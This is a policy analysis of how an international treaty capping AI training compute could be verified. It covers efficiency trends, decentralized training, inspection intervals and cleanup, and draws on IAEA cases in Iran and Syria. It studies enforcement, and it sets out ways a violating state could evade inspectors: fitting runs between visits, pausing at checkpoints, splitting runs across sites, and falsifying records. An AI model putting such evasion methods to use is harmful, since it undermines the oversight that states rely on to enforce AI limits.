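Better methods shorten the run needed to reach a given capability, even on the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 90 days to train today would take 30 days after one year and 10 days after two. If the developer also moved to the largest site available each year, the time would fall almost tenfold annually, to about 9 days after one year and less than a day after two.

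Two publications give similar rates but add little independent support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of a factor of two to six a year, relying on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates. Its estimate for pretraining, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. Another estimate, a factor of 3.2 a year, is for the cost of running models rather than training them.

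Estimates from more recent models vary far more. The table shows how each would change the length of a run that now takes 90 days, if the chips stayed the same.

| Source | Gain per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 56 days | 35 days |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 3 times | 30 days | 10 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 15 days | 2.5 days |
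| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 times | 9 days | 22 hours |
| MIRI | 20 times | 4.5 days | 5 hours |

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The lowest comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds the data and model size fixed and so leaves out any gain from better data. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and includes post-training. The analysis produced rates of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how the results for different levels of ability were combined, and the forecast of 20 times has an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

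The data behind the recent estimates is also poor. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that carelessly extending this one-month gain over a year implies an absurd yearly gain of 5¹² times, or about 240 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Its writer, who also worked on the threefold estimate, says the number might change from one day to the next.

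The appropriate rate for a treaty depends on what the violator wants. A state that wants to match an existing model can train on that model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The high catch-up rates are relevant in this case because they include gains from distillation. Distillation is less help to a violator that wants a model more capable than any existing one, so one of the lower rates is probably a better guide there.

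### Magic's results

Differences in training efficiency between developers can be larger than several years of average progress. In September 2026, Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the run at about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the Magic run, and its cost at about $500,000. On 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, the run would take less than five days. A run 50 times as large would take nearly eight months on the same chips.

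Magic compared the models by how well they predicted text that was not in its training data. The gain was 48 times on private computer code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on worked solutions to mathematical problems. Among research papers, it ranged from 21 times in mathematics to 120 times in computer science. The company wants to automate programming and AI research and gave less priority to subjects such as local news, so the 50-times figure does not measure efficiency on every subject. The comparison covers only pretraining.

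The result does not establish a rate of 50 times a year either, because Magic made its improvements over more than a year. Magic attributes them to tens of changes to the model's design, training procedure and data. As examples of more ordinary progress, it cites gains of 2.5 times for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark, both relative to Kimi K2. K3 came out about a year after K2, so its gain is close to Epoch AI's threefold estimate.

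Under MIRI's draft, Magic's run would need approval but would be well below the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for a ban. Training the model it matched took about eight times that much compute. Inspectors who assumed threefold annual progress would have expected the reduction in compute between the two runs to take more than three and a half years.

### Training that starts from an existing model

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3 with reinforcement learning, is the best-documented case of a run that skips pretraining. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, for about 198 hours on 512 H800s. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. Together, the two runs took less than 12 days and used about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining.

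R1's 80 hours of reinforcement learning might not violate MIRI's ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP. If the chips had worked as fast as they did in V3's pretraining, that run would have used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning about 1.2 × 10²³. The real totals were probably lower, because chips perform fewer operations per second while the model is generating its attempts.

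More chips would also shorten reinforcement learning, though probably not in proportion, because a single long attempt can delay the next weight update. Developers now use more reinforcement learning, so training a current reasoning model this way might take weeks on 512 chips. But R1 shows inspectors that a major gain in ability can take only days on a cluster a quarter the size of the one that trained V3.

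How an agreement counts models also matters. Epoch AI's projections count R1 and V3 as one model because R1 did not involve a new pretraining run, though Epoch acknowledges that some of the variants this leaves out could be significant. A treaty that counted only pretraining would miss those variants, which MIRI's separate limit on post-training is meant to cover.

### Can lower thresholds offset the trend?

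If training efficiency triples each year, a compute threshold must fall by about 9 percent a month to keep prohibiting the same capability. The shortest prohibited run also gets shorter, so lowering the threshold doesn't restore any of the time inspectors lose. If everyone had Magic's methods, about 2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what otherwise takes 10²⁴, and 1,000 H100s could perform that much computation in 14 hours.

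Lower thresholds also bring more runs under the rules. By May 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Even for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the median projection was about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those projections assume no treaty, but they indicate how many developers would have to change their plans or apply for approval.

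Raising the threshold would leave fewer runs to check, and each forbidden run would last longer. But developers could use every improvement in method since the agreement began to train models just under the limit, so the treaty would permit steadily more capable models.

### Can limits on chips offset it?

A cap on chips does lengthen runs. For a forbidden run to last at least 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the violator must have no more than the following number of H100-equivalents available for it:

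- 325 for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP
- 32,500 for 10²⁶ FLOP
- 163,000 for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If efficiency triples every year, each cap on chips would have to fall by two thirds a year to keep the run for a given capability at 90 days. At MIRI's limit, such a cap would also rule out ordinary AI services at close to their present scale. Horinger has about 250 times as many chips as the first cap allows, and Colossus 2 has about 4,500 times.

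A freeze on the number of chips would be less drastic. It would stop clusters from growing, so run times for a given capability would fall about threefold a year instead of tenfold. Existing clusters would stay as fast as they are, and the largest could already pass 10²⁴ FLOP in hours.

Caps are more useful for sites that inspectors never visit. At 40 percent utilization, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if methods improved threefold a year, a violator that waited two years could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run done with today's methods in less than seven months on the same chips. If they improved tenfold a year, it would take 18 days. A cap that is safe when a treaty begins could become too high within two years, unless the treaty also succeeds in restricting research.

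Limits on computation might also slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the efficiency gains that the paper measured at the scale of 2023's largest runs. Much of the seemingly steady progress in methods may therefore have come from using a few old methods on ever larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growth in computation.

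This is some reason to expect slower progress under a treaty, but the evidence is weak. The paper's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, and notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Magic found its savings with runs roughly at or below MIRI's limit, so a violator could do the same kind of research without a large cluster.

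## Training spread across many sites

A cap on the size of unmonitored clusters is designed for a violator who does a whole run on one cluster. In decentralized training, a developer trains one model on chips at several sites, and the sites exchange data much less often than chips in a single cluster do. If a violator spreads a run over declared sites, inspectors have more places to find it and more time to do so. If the sites are undeclared, or too small to need declaring, scheduled visits don't include them.

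### How several sites train one model

Chips in an ordinary cluster exchange results several times a second, which takes far faster connections than the internet offers. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that sites can instead train mostly on their own and combine their work every few minutes. The method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, has five steps:

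1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site compares its new weights with the ones it started from, to find how much each weight has changed.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. The training software uses the average, along with the direction of earlier changes, to update the shared model. Every site receives the new version and returns to step 2.

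The paper's tests used small models, with up to 400 million weights. In the main test, eight groups of chips exchanged weight changes every 500 steps, and the resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation.

DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights in total, is a good example of how much network traffic the method saves. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long the sites would spend exchanging data if they trained such a model in the ordinary way over home internet connections, with an upload speed of 60 million bits per second:

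- Data per exchange, sent and received: 2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits
- Time per exchange: 4.3 × 10¹³ / 60 million ≈ 8.3 days
- Number of exchanges: 14.8 trillion tokens / 63 million per batch ≈ 235,000
- Total: 235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 5,300 years

With one exchange every 500 steps, there would be only 470 exchanges, which would take about 11 years. Developers also compress the changes before sending them. One large run in 2026 exchanged changes every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, which together cut traffic about 4,400-fold. The same reduction would bring the 5,300 years down to 15 months, and business connections, which are much faster than 60 million bits per second, would shorten that further.

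The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation. Epoch AI estimates that training on eight sites instead of one is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

### Demonstrations over the open internet

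The largest training run over the internet documented by March 2026 was Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how anyone with suitable chips could join. In each round, software scored the participants' contributions and used at most 20 of them, 17 on average. The sites trained for 20 minutes per round and then spent 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, so the chips were training 94.5 percent of the time. At roughly 200 million tokens a round, the full 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 80 days. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

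| Run | Weights | Size (FLOP) | Participants | Size relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at a time | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 in all | 1/19,000 |

All three runs would have needed approval under MIRI's draft, but none reached the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for its general ban. Covenant-72B came within a factor of about two. Its participants were each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s. The draft allows only 16 outside monitored facilities, so inspectors would have had access to every site with that much hardware.

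Pluralis-8B used much smaller equipment, mostly consumer graphics chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports that training took 40 days and achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized run on H100s. The developers split the model between participants, so each held only some of its layers and nobody had all the weights. An inspector would find a complete copy of the model at a DiLoCo site, but only a fragment at one of these sites.

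### Training across a company's own data centers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community runs over the internet from a large company's runs across its own distant clusters. The company can lay dedicated fiber between its sites and exchange results at every training step, as in an ordinary cluster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, across 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

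Companies have already spread training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. With methods like DiLoCo, a company may not need new cables. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 billion bits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide.

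Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power for them. If they spread a run across several sites, the sites will probably be too large to hide, and inspectors will already know about them. Even so, each site may do a permitted amount of training while the total is over the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit into small sums to avoid a reporting rule. An inspectorate therefore has to add up training across sites, and operators should have to declare which of their sites work together.

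### Visits to declared sites

Suppose a run uses k declared sites and lasts T days, and inspectors visit each site every I days. On average, the number of visits to participating sites during the run is

k × T / I

The expected number of visits that reveal the run is the expected number of visits to participating sites multiplied by the chance that inspectors at such a site recognize the run. If visiting any one site can expose the whole run, each additional site gives inspectors another chance to detect it.

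For example, suppose a violator with 1,000 H100s wants a model as good as one from an ordinary run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At one site and 40 percent utilization, the run takes 29 days. Epoch AI's estimate implies that a run spread across ten sites of 100 H100s each needs about 1.6 times as much computation, so it takes 46 days. Inspectors visit each declared site every 90 days.

| Where the chips are | Length of run | Average visits during the run |
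|---|---|---|
| One declared site | 29 days | 0.3 |
| Ten declared sites | 46 days | 5.1 |
| Five declared and five undeclared sites | 46 days | 2.6 |
| Ten undeclared sites | 46 days | 0 |

Spreading the run over ten declared sites raises the average number of visits about 16-fold. Most of the increase comes from the number of sites and the rest from the longer run. Even if inspectors recognized the run on only one visit in five, they could expect to recognize it about once.

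The timing of the visits matters too. If inspectors went to all ten sites on the same day every 90 days, the operator could fit the whole run between two rounds. If they spread the visits evenly, they would inspect one site every nine days, and at least five visits would fall within any 46-day run.

Each of the ten sites does about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the threshold for MIRI's general ban. An inspector who checked only one site's total could mistake its work for a smaller run, which the inspectorate might have approved. Inspectors would also need to find out where the starting weights came from and whether the site was exchanging weight changes with other sites.

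### Sites that leave and rejoin

An operator who knows about an inspection in advance could remove the site from the run and let the others continue. Douillard and colleagues simulated lost connections by giving each site a 50 percent chance of missing any exchange, and prediction error rose by only 2.1 percent. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures during Pluralis-8B's 40-day training run.

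Newer methods are designed for such interruptions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so at least one failed every minute. When divided into eight independent groups, the chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful training, compared with 58 percent in a conventional system that can also continue on fewer chips. The resulting models were about equally good.

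In the ten-site example, suppose a site drops out of training for five days around each announced visit. Five visits would remove 25 site-days of training and lengthen the run by about two and a half days. If all the chips were at one site, a single visit would stop the whole run for five days. Decentralized training therefore makes announced visits much less disruptive for a violator.

Announcing visits to all ten sites at once would remove this advantage, because the operator would have to stop the whole run and clean up every site at the same time. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network because, although inspecting even one site can produce evidence that exposes the rest, the run may continue elsewhere in the meantime. An inspectorate could spread out its routine visits, give as little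 notice as possible, and keep enough staff in reserve to visit every linked site at once if one looked suspicious.

Slower training also lengthens the exposure window, the period in which an announced visit would still find evidence of the run. This window is longer than the run if cleanup takes longer than the notice period. But if the sites can finish their cleanup within the notice period, announced visits may find nothing at any of the ten sites, no matter how long the run lasts.

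Inspectors could also restrict the connections of declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the data that can flow into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer customers' questions, which takes little data, but could not take part efficiently in a larger training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that such limits are "increasingly questionable" because new training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth. So a limit based on older methods could be too loose.

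### How serious is the threat?

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs over the internet will catch up with frontier runs this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralized runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so they would need about five and a half years to catch up even if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable, but doubts that these projects can gather enough chips. Frontier companies have little reason to help, since they can build their own, more efficient data centers.

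Rahman, who works at MIRI, considers a well-funded developer that deliberately keeps every cluster at or below 16 H100-equivalents. The analysis uses a computer model of training over ordinary internet connections and allows up to two years for the run. The table gives the cheapest way to pass each of three thresholds in this computer model. Its last column adjusts for the limited memory of small clusters, which forces the developer to train a model that is too small on too much data.

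| Threshold (FLOP) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Ordinary run of equal quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The figures for larger runs are much less certain. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and up to 16 copies, and extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B later matched or exceeded several of the predictions, but it was far smaller than most of the runs in the table.

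The two analyses answer different questions, and they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI asks whether volunteers and small companies could match frontier training runs, whereas MIRI's limit is 500 times smaller than the largest known run. Epoch AI estimates how far volunteer networks could grow by looking at Folding@home, a project that pooled home computers for medical research. At its peak speed, Folding@home would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or 20 times MIRI's limit. A state would not need volunteers, because it could buy the chips or take them from its own data centers.

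Decentralized training is already a serious problem for an agreement that bans runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a much smaller one if the limit is 10²⁶ or above. At that size, a violator would need thousands of small sites and billions of dollars of hardware, and the resulting model would be about as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth the size. Rahman points out that anyone who installs or maintains the equipment could report the violation.

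### Why some proposals set very low cluster limits

Small clusters can add up to a large one, so an agreement's cluster limit has to account for combined clusters. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, partly to make it hard to combine unmonitored clusters.

Other proposals allow larger clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, including Miotti's and Aguirre's, which would each ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column here shows how many clusters, each just below the proposal's size limit, could together reach its compute threshold for a ban within a year at 40 percent utilization.

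| Proposal | Cluster size that triggers oversight | Ban on training (FLOP) | Clusters needed to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Miotti | About 100 H100s | 10²⁷ | About 800 |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | 10²⁷ | About 80 |

MIRI's proposal has by far the lowest limit on cluster size, but its threshold for banned training is a thousand times lower than those in the other two proposals, so a violator would need the fewest clusters to reach it. MIRI would have to lower its cluster limit to a single H100 to require 80 clusters, as Aguirre's proposal does. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lower limits would make tracking harder and more intrusive, since inspectors would have to deal with many more small owners.

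Rahman proposes limiting memory as well as speed, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and a cluster of them can train a much larger model than 16 H100s can. Requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. A violator would need about five times as many clusters to train a model of the same quality.

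Inspectors need another reason to visit sites that fall below an agreement's limit. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on finding secret data centers. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but Rahman expects this to work very poorly because a run spread across many sites can use less bandwidth than an ordinary household connection provides. Rahman prefers challenge inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and a chip registry that verifies locations. If the violator is a state, however, Rahman rates whistleblower programs as weak and the inspections and registry as only moderately effective.

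## Whether a run and its cleanup fit between scheduled visits

An operator that knows the inspection dates can finish a forbidden run and clean up between two visits if the interval is long enough for both. More frequent visits shorten the interval, but the operator can pause the run at a checkpoint before each visit and resume it afterwards. Detection then depends mainly on whether the operator can make the site look compliant within the notice it gets, and whether any evidence survives the cleanup.

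### Fitting a run between two visits

Let T be the run time, E the cleanup time and I the inspection interval. If the operator starts as soon as the inspectors leave, the whole operation fits between two visits when

T + E ≤ I

Suppose again that inspectors come every 90 days and that cleanup takes three days. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 96,000 H100s takes 30 days, or 33 with cleanup, so the operator could do it twice between visits. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes 145 days, which is too long to fit between visits.

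The same condition gives the largest run that fits. A cluster of n chips with peak speed r and utilization u can train for the time I − E, in which it performs

F = n × r × u × (I − E)

In 87 days of training, 10,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 30 times MIRI's general limit. Colossus 2 could perform 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, about nine times as much as the largest known run. The operator of a very large site could therefore complete any known run between quarterly visits.

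If the interval between visits is shorter than the run and cleanup combined (T + E), at least one visit must fall during the run or the cleanup. A slow cleanup helps inspectors because the site looks suspicious for longer. Visits every 32 days would be enough to catch the 30-day run, provided the inspectors recognized what they saw.

### Stopping a run before it finishes

Inspectors who arrive during the cleanup may be able to prove a violation, but by then the model exists. Stopping the run takes a stricter schedule. In the worst case the operator starts just after a visit, and the next one comes I days later. The inspectorate then needs some time, R, to analyze what its inspectors found and get the run stopped. The run must still be going at that point, so

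I + R < T

The table compares the two conditions, assuming three days of cleanup and 14 days for analysis and response. Both figures are invented.

| Run | Run time | Interval needed to catch the run or its cleanup | Interval needed to stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 145 days | Under 148 days | Under 131 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 96,000 H100s | 30 days | Under 33 days | Under 16 days |
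| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1,000,000 H100s | 15 days | Under 18 days | Under 1 day |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 3 days | Under 6 days | Impossible |

The two conditions are nearly the same for long runs, but response time matters most for short ones. If the inspectorate takes two weeks to act, no schedule of visits can stop a three-day run.

The stricter condition matters more for AI than for most weapons because a finished model is harder to contain. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying rules on training, points out that once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics chips. Inspectors who discover a secret store of uranium can seal and weigh it, but if they discover a finished training run, they have no way of knowing how many copies of the model exist.

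Late detection still has some value. Shavit assumes a violator who will break the rules only if it can keep looking compliant, and the prospect of being discovered a month after the run would deter such a violator as much as the prospect of being discovered during it. A state that expected a decisive advantage from the model might accept being found out. Scher and Thiergart suggest security measures that keep a model's weights from leaving a data center, mainly so that inspectors can monitor how the owner uses the model. These measures could make late detection more useful, but only if they were already in place and the violator could not get around them.

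Stopping a run also leaves the operator with a checkpoint. If visits come every 90 days and analysis and response take 14 days, the inspectorate would stop the 145-day run on day 104. By then the operator would have used about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly as much as Grok 3 took. If the treaty's limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have passed it on day 29. For prevention, T should therefore be the time needed to reach the limit, regardless of the operator's planned total.

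Shavit proposes looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit. MIRI's draft already allows for this by requiring approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, 1 percent of the threshold for its general ban. On 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, an unapproved run would become a violation after about seven hours and would take another 29 days to reach the ban threshold. Inspectors would therefore have nearly the whole run to find evidence of a violation, but on 10,000 chips that would be less than three days.

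### How long cleanup takes

Cleanup time depends on what the inspectors examine. Wasil and colleagues expect them to review records and transcripts of large training runs and to check chips for tampering. The operator would have to deal with the stored data, the equipment and its recent use, and the people who worked on the run.

Data is probably the quickest of these to remove. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the US government's standard guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. Cyber Compliance Watch summarizes its three methods: "clear" protects against casual recovery, "purge" protects against laboratory techniques, and "destroy" makes the storage device unusable. For encrypted data, organizations commonly use cryptographic erase, which removes the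 key instead of the data. Because the key is tiny, the size of a checkpoint makes little difference to how long this takes.

NIST wrote the guidance for organizations that want to keep data confidential when they discard or reuse equipment. A treaty violator also has to worry that missing data can look suspicious. If a site has declared three months of work but has no records for one of those months, inspectors will ask why.

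Making the rest of the site consistent with its declaration would probably take longer. The chips have to be back in the declared arrangement, doing their declared work. Work schedules, power use and customer accounts for the preceding weeks have to agree with one another. Employees have to give inspectors the same story, and some may not want to. The time this takes depends on the number of people and records involved, and an inspectorate could not measure it in advance. The inspectorate also should not assume that the operator leaves all the work until the run is over.

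Cloud providers hold some of the records of their customers' training runs. A customer that had trained a forbidden model could not clean up those records itself, though a government might order the provider to change them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a provider compiles its allocation logs, bills and usage figures so that an auditor can add up the FLOP each customer received. Providers would need to share information for these audits, because a customer can split its work among several providers.

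To hide a run, a data center would have to falsify its records to account for the chip-hours the run used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. At a site with 10,000 H100s, that is 3 percent of all the chip-hours in a 90-day interval, and an auditor might notice the gap. At Colossus 2 it is 0.02 percent, much less than the ordinary uncertainty about how busy the chips were. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use 11 percent of Colossus 2's chip-hours in the same interval and would be far harder to hide. Compute accounting is therefore a much better check on a high compute threshold than on MIRI's.

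### Why nuclear sites are harder to clean

Work with uranium scatters microscopic particles that can survive renovation and even demolition, which gives nuclear inspectors an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, looks for these particles by taking "environmental samples", such as dust wiped from surfaces.

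One well-documented case is the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 Iran said it had made parts there for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but had never tested them with nuclear material. Inspectors first visited in March. In July Iran refused to let them take samples, but it agreed in August. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the inspectors noticed "considerable modification of the premises" since their first visit, which the agency warned might make the sampling less accurate. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory.

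According to the IAEA's November 2003 report of the same title, the samples still contained particles of high and low enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kilograms of gas that Iran had earlier said leaked from its cylinders. Iran blamed the particles on contaminated parts bought abroad, and the IAEA was still investigating the particles' origin in November.

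In another Iranian case, unreported experiments in converting uranium ended in 1993, and until August 2003 Iran denied having done them. It admitted the work only after the IAEA unexpectedly found depleted uranium in waste from other experiments. By then, Iran said, the laboratory and the section it belonged to no longer existed.

Syria had even more time to clean up. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour that turned out to be an unfinished nuclear reactor. Inspectors got access nine months later, on 23 June 2008. The IAEA (2010) reported that they could take samples, but that Syria did not let them examine debris or documents from the destroyed building. The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium of a type that Syria had not declared. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the information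 that prompted the investigation had described a reactor that was not yet operating.

The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but firmer confirmation came only after a change of government. The old government had obstructed the investigation and cleared the site, while the new one allowed an excavation (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The excavation uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor (Zappei, September 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The IAEA also found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal that the old government had never declared.

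Computation leaves nothing comparable behind. A chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions, unless something recorded what it did. The finished model fits on a drive, whereas the Syrian uranium included 55 tonnes of fuel rods. E may be many years for some kinds of evidence at a nuclear site, so inspectors can visit infrequently and still find that evidence, but E may be days for a data center.

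Particle evidence is also slow. About five weeks passed between the sampling at Kalaye Electric and the meeting at which the IAEA discussed the results with Iran. An inspectorate that needed that long to respond could not stop a 30-day training run, even if it took samples on the first day.

### Pausing for each visit

Instead of fitting the whole run between two visits, an operator can also pause it at a checkpoint before each visit and resume once the inspectors have left. Large runs routinely stop and restart, as Meta's did.

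If each visit costs the operator d days of training, including cleanup, the visit itself and the restart, then I − d days remain in each cycle. The total time is

T × I / (I − d)

If inspectors visit every 30 days and each visit pauses training for three days, the operator trains for 27 of every 30 days, so a 90-day run takes 100 days. The 145-day run that did not fit into a 90-day interval would take 150 days with pauses.

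More frequent visits slow the run, but they make it impossible only when the interval between visits is as short as the time lost to each one. They also give inspectors more chances to notice a mistake. The last column of the table assumes that each visit has a 5 percent chance of exposing the run despite the cleanup.

| Days between visits | Time for 90 days of training | Visits during the run | Chance of exposure |
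|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 93 days | 1 | 5% |
| 30 | 100 days | 3 | 14% |
| 14 | 115 days | 8 | 34% |
| 7 | 158 days | 22 | 68% |
| 4 | 360 days | About 90 | 99% |
| 3 | Never finishes | – | – |

The chances in the last column are probably too high for frequent visits. They were calculated as if each visit were independent, but a cleanup that deceived inspectors in March will probably deceive them in April if they check the same things. An inspectorate could counter this by changing what it examines from one visit to the next. If it never does, and the operator has found a reliable routine, the chance of exposure stays close to 5 percent however often inspectors come.

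Each pause also burdens the operator, who has to store the checkpoint somewhere during the visit, rely on the people who move it to keep quiet, and switch from declared work back to training afterward. Even so, a schedule that looks strict relative to run time may delay a patient violator by only a few weeks.

### How notice decides the outcome

When the schedule is published, the operator has the whole interval between visits as notice. An inspectorate can shorten that notice by keeping each date secret until N days before the visit. Whether this helps depends on how N compares with E.

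Suppose the inspectors announce a visit while the run is in progress. The operator stops at once and cleans up. If E is no longer than N, the site looks compliant when the inspectors arrive, and they could come every week without finding anything. If E is longer than N, they arrive in the middle of the cleanup. The same is true if they announce the visit after the run has ended but early enough to arrive before the cleanup is complete. The exposure window, W, is therefore

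W = T + E − N, if N is shorter than E

W = 0, otherwise

For a 30-day run with three days of cleanup, one day's notice gives a window of 32 days and two days' notice gives 31. Three days' notice gives no window, regardless of the length of the run or the number of visits.

In practice the cutoff would be less sharp, because some traces take longer to remove than others. A day's notice might be enough to delete the checkpoints but not to rewrite a month of work records or prepare dozens of employees for interviews. Each reduction in notice leaves more for the inspectors to find. An inspectorate that can make only a few visits would gain more by cutting the notice from four days to one than by doubling the number of visits.

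Shavit notes that a chip's owner might also put off installing the software that logs its activity until shortly before inspectors arrive, and proposes that chips confirm remotely, at an earlier date, that the software is running. The inspectorate would then have a dated record from outside the notice period.

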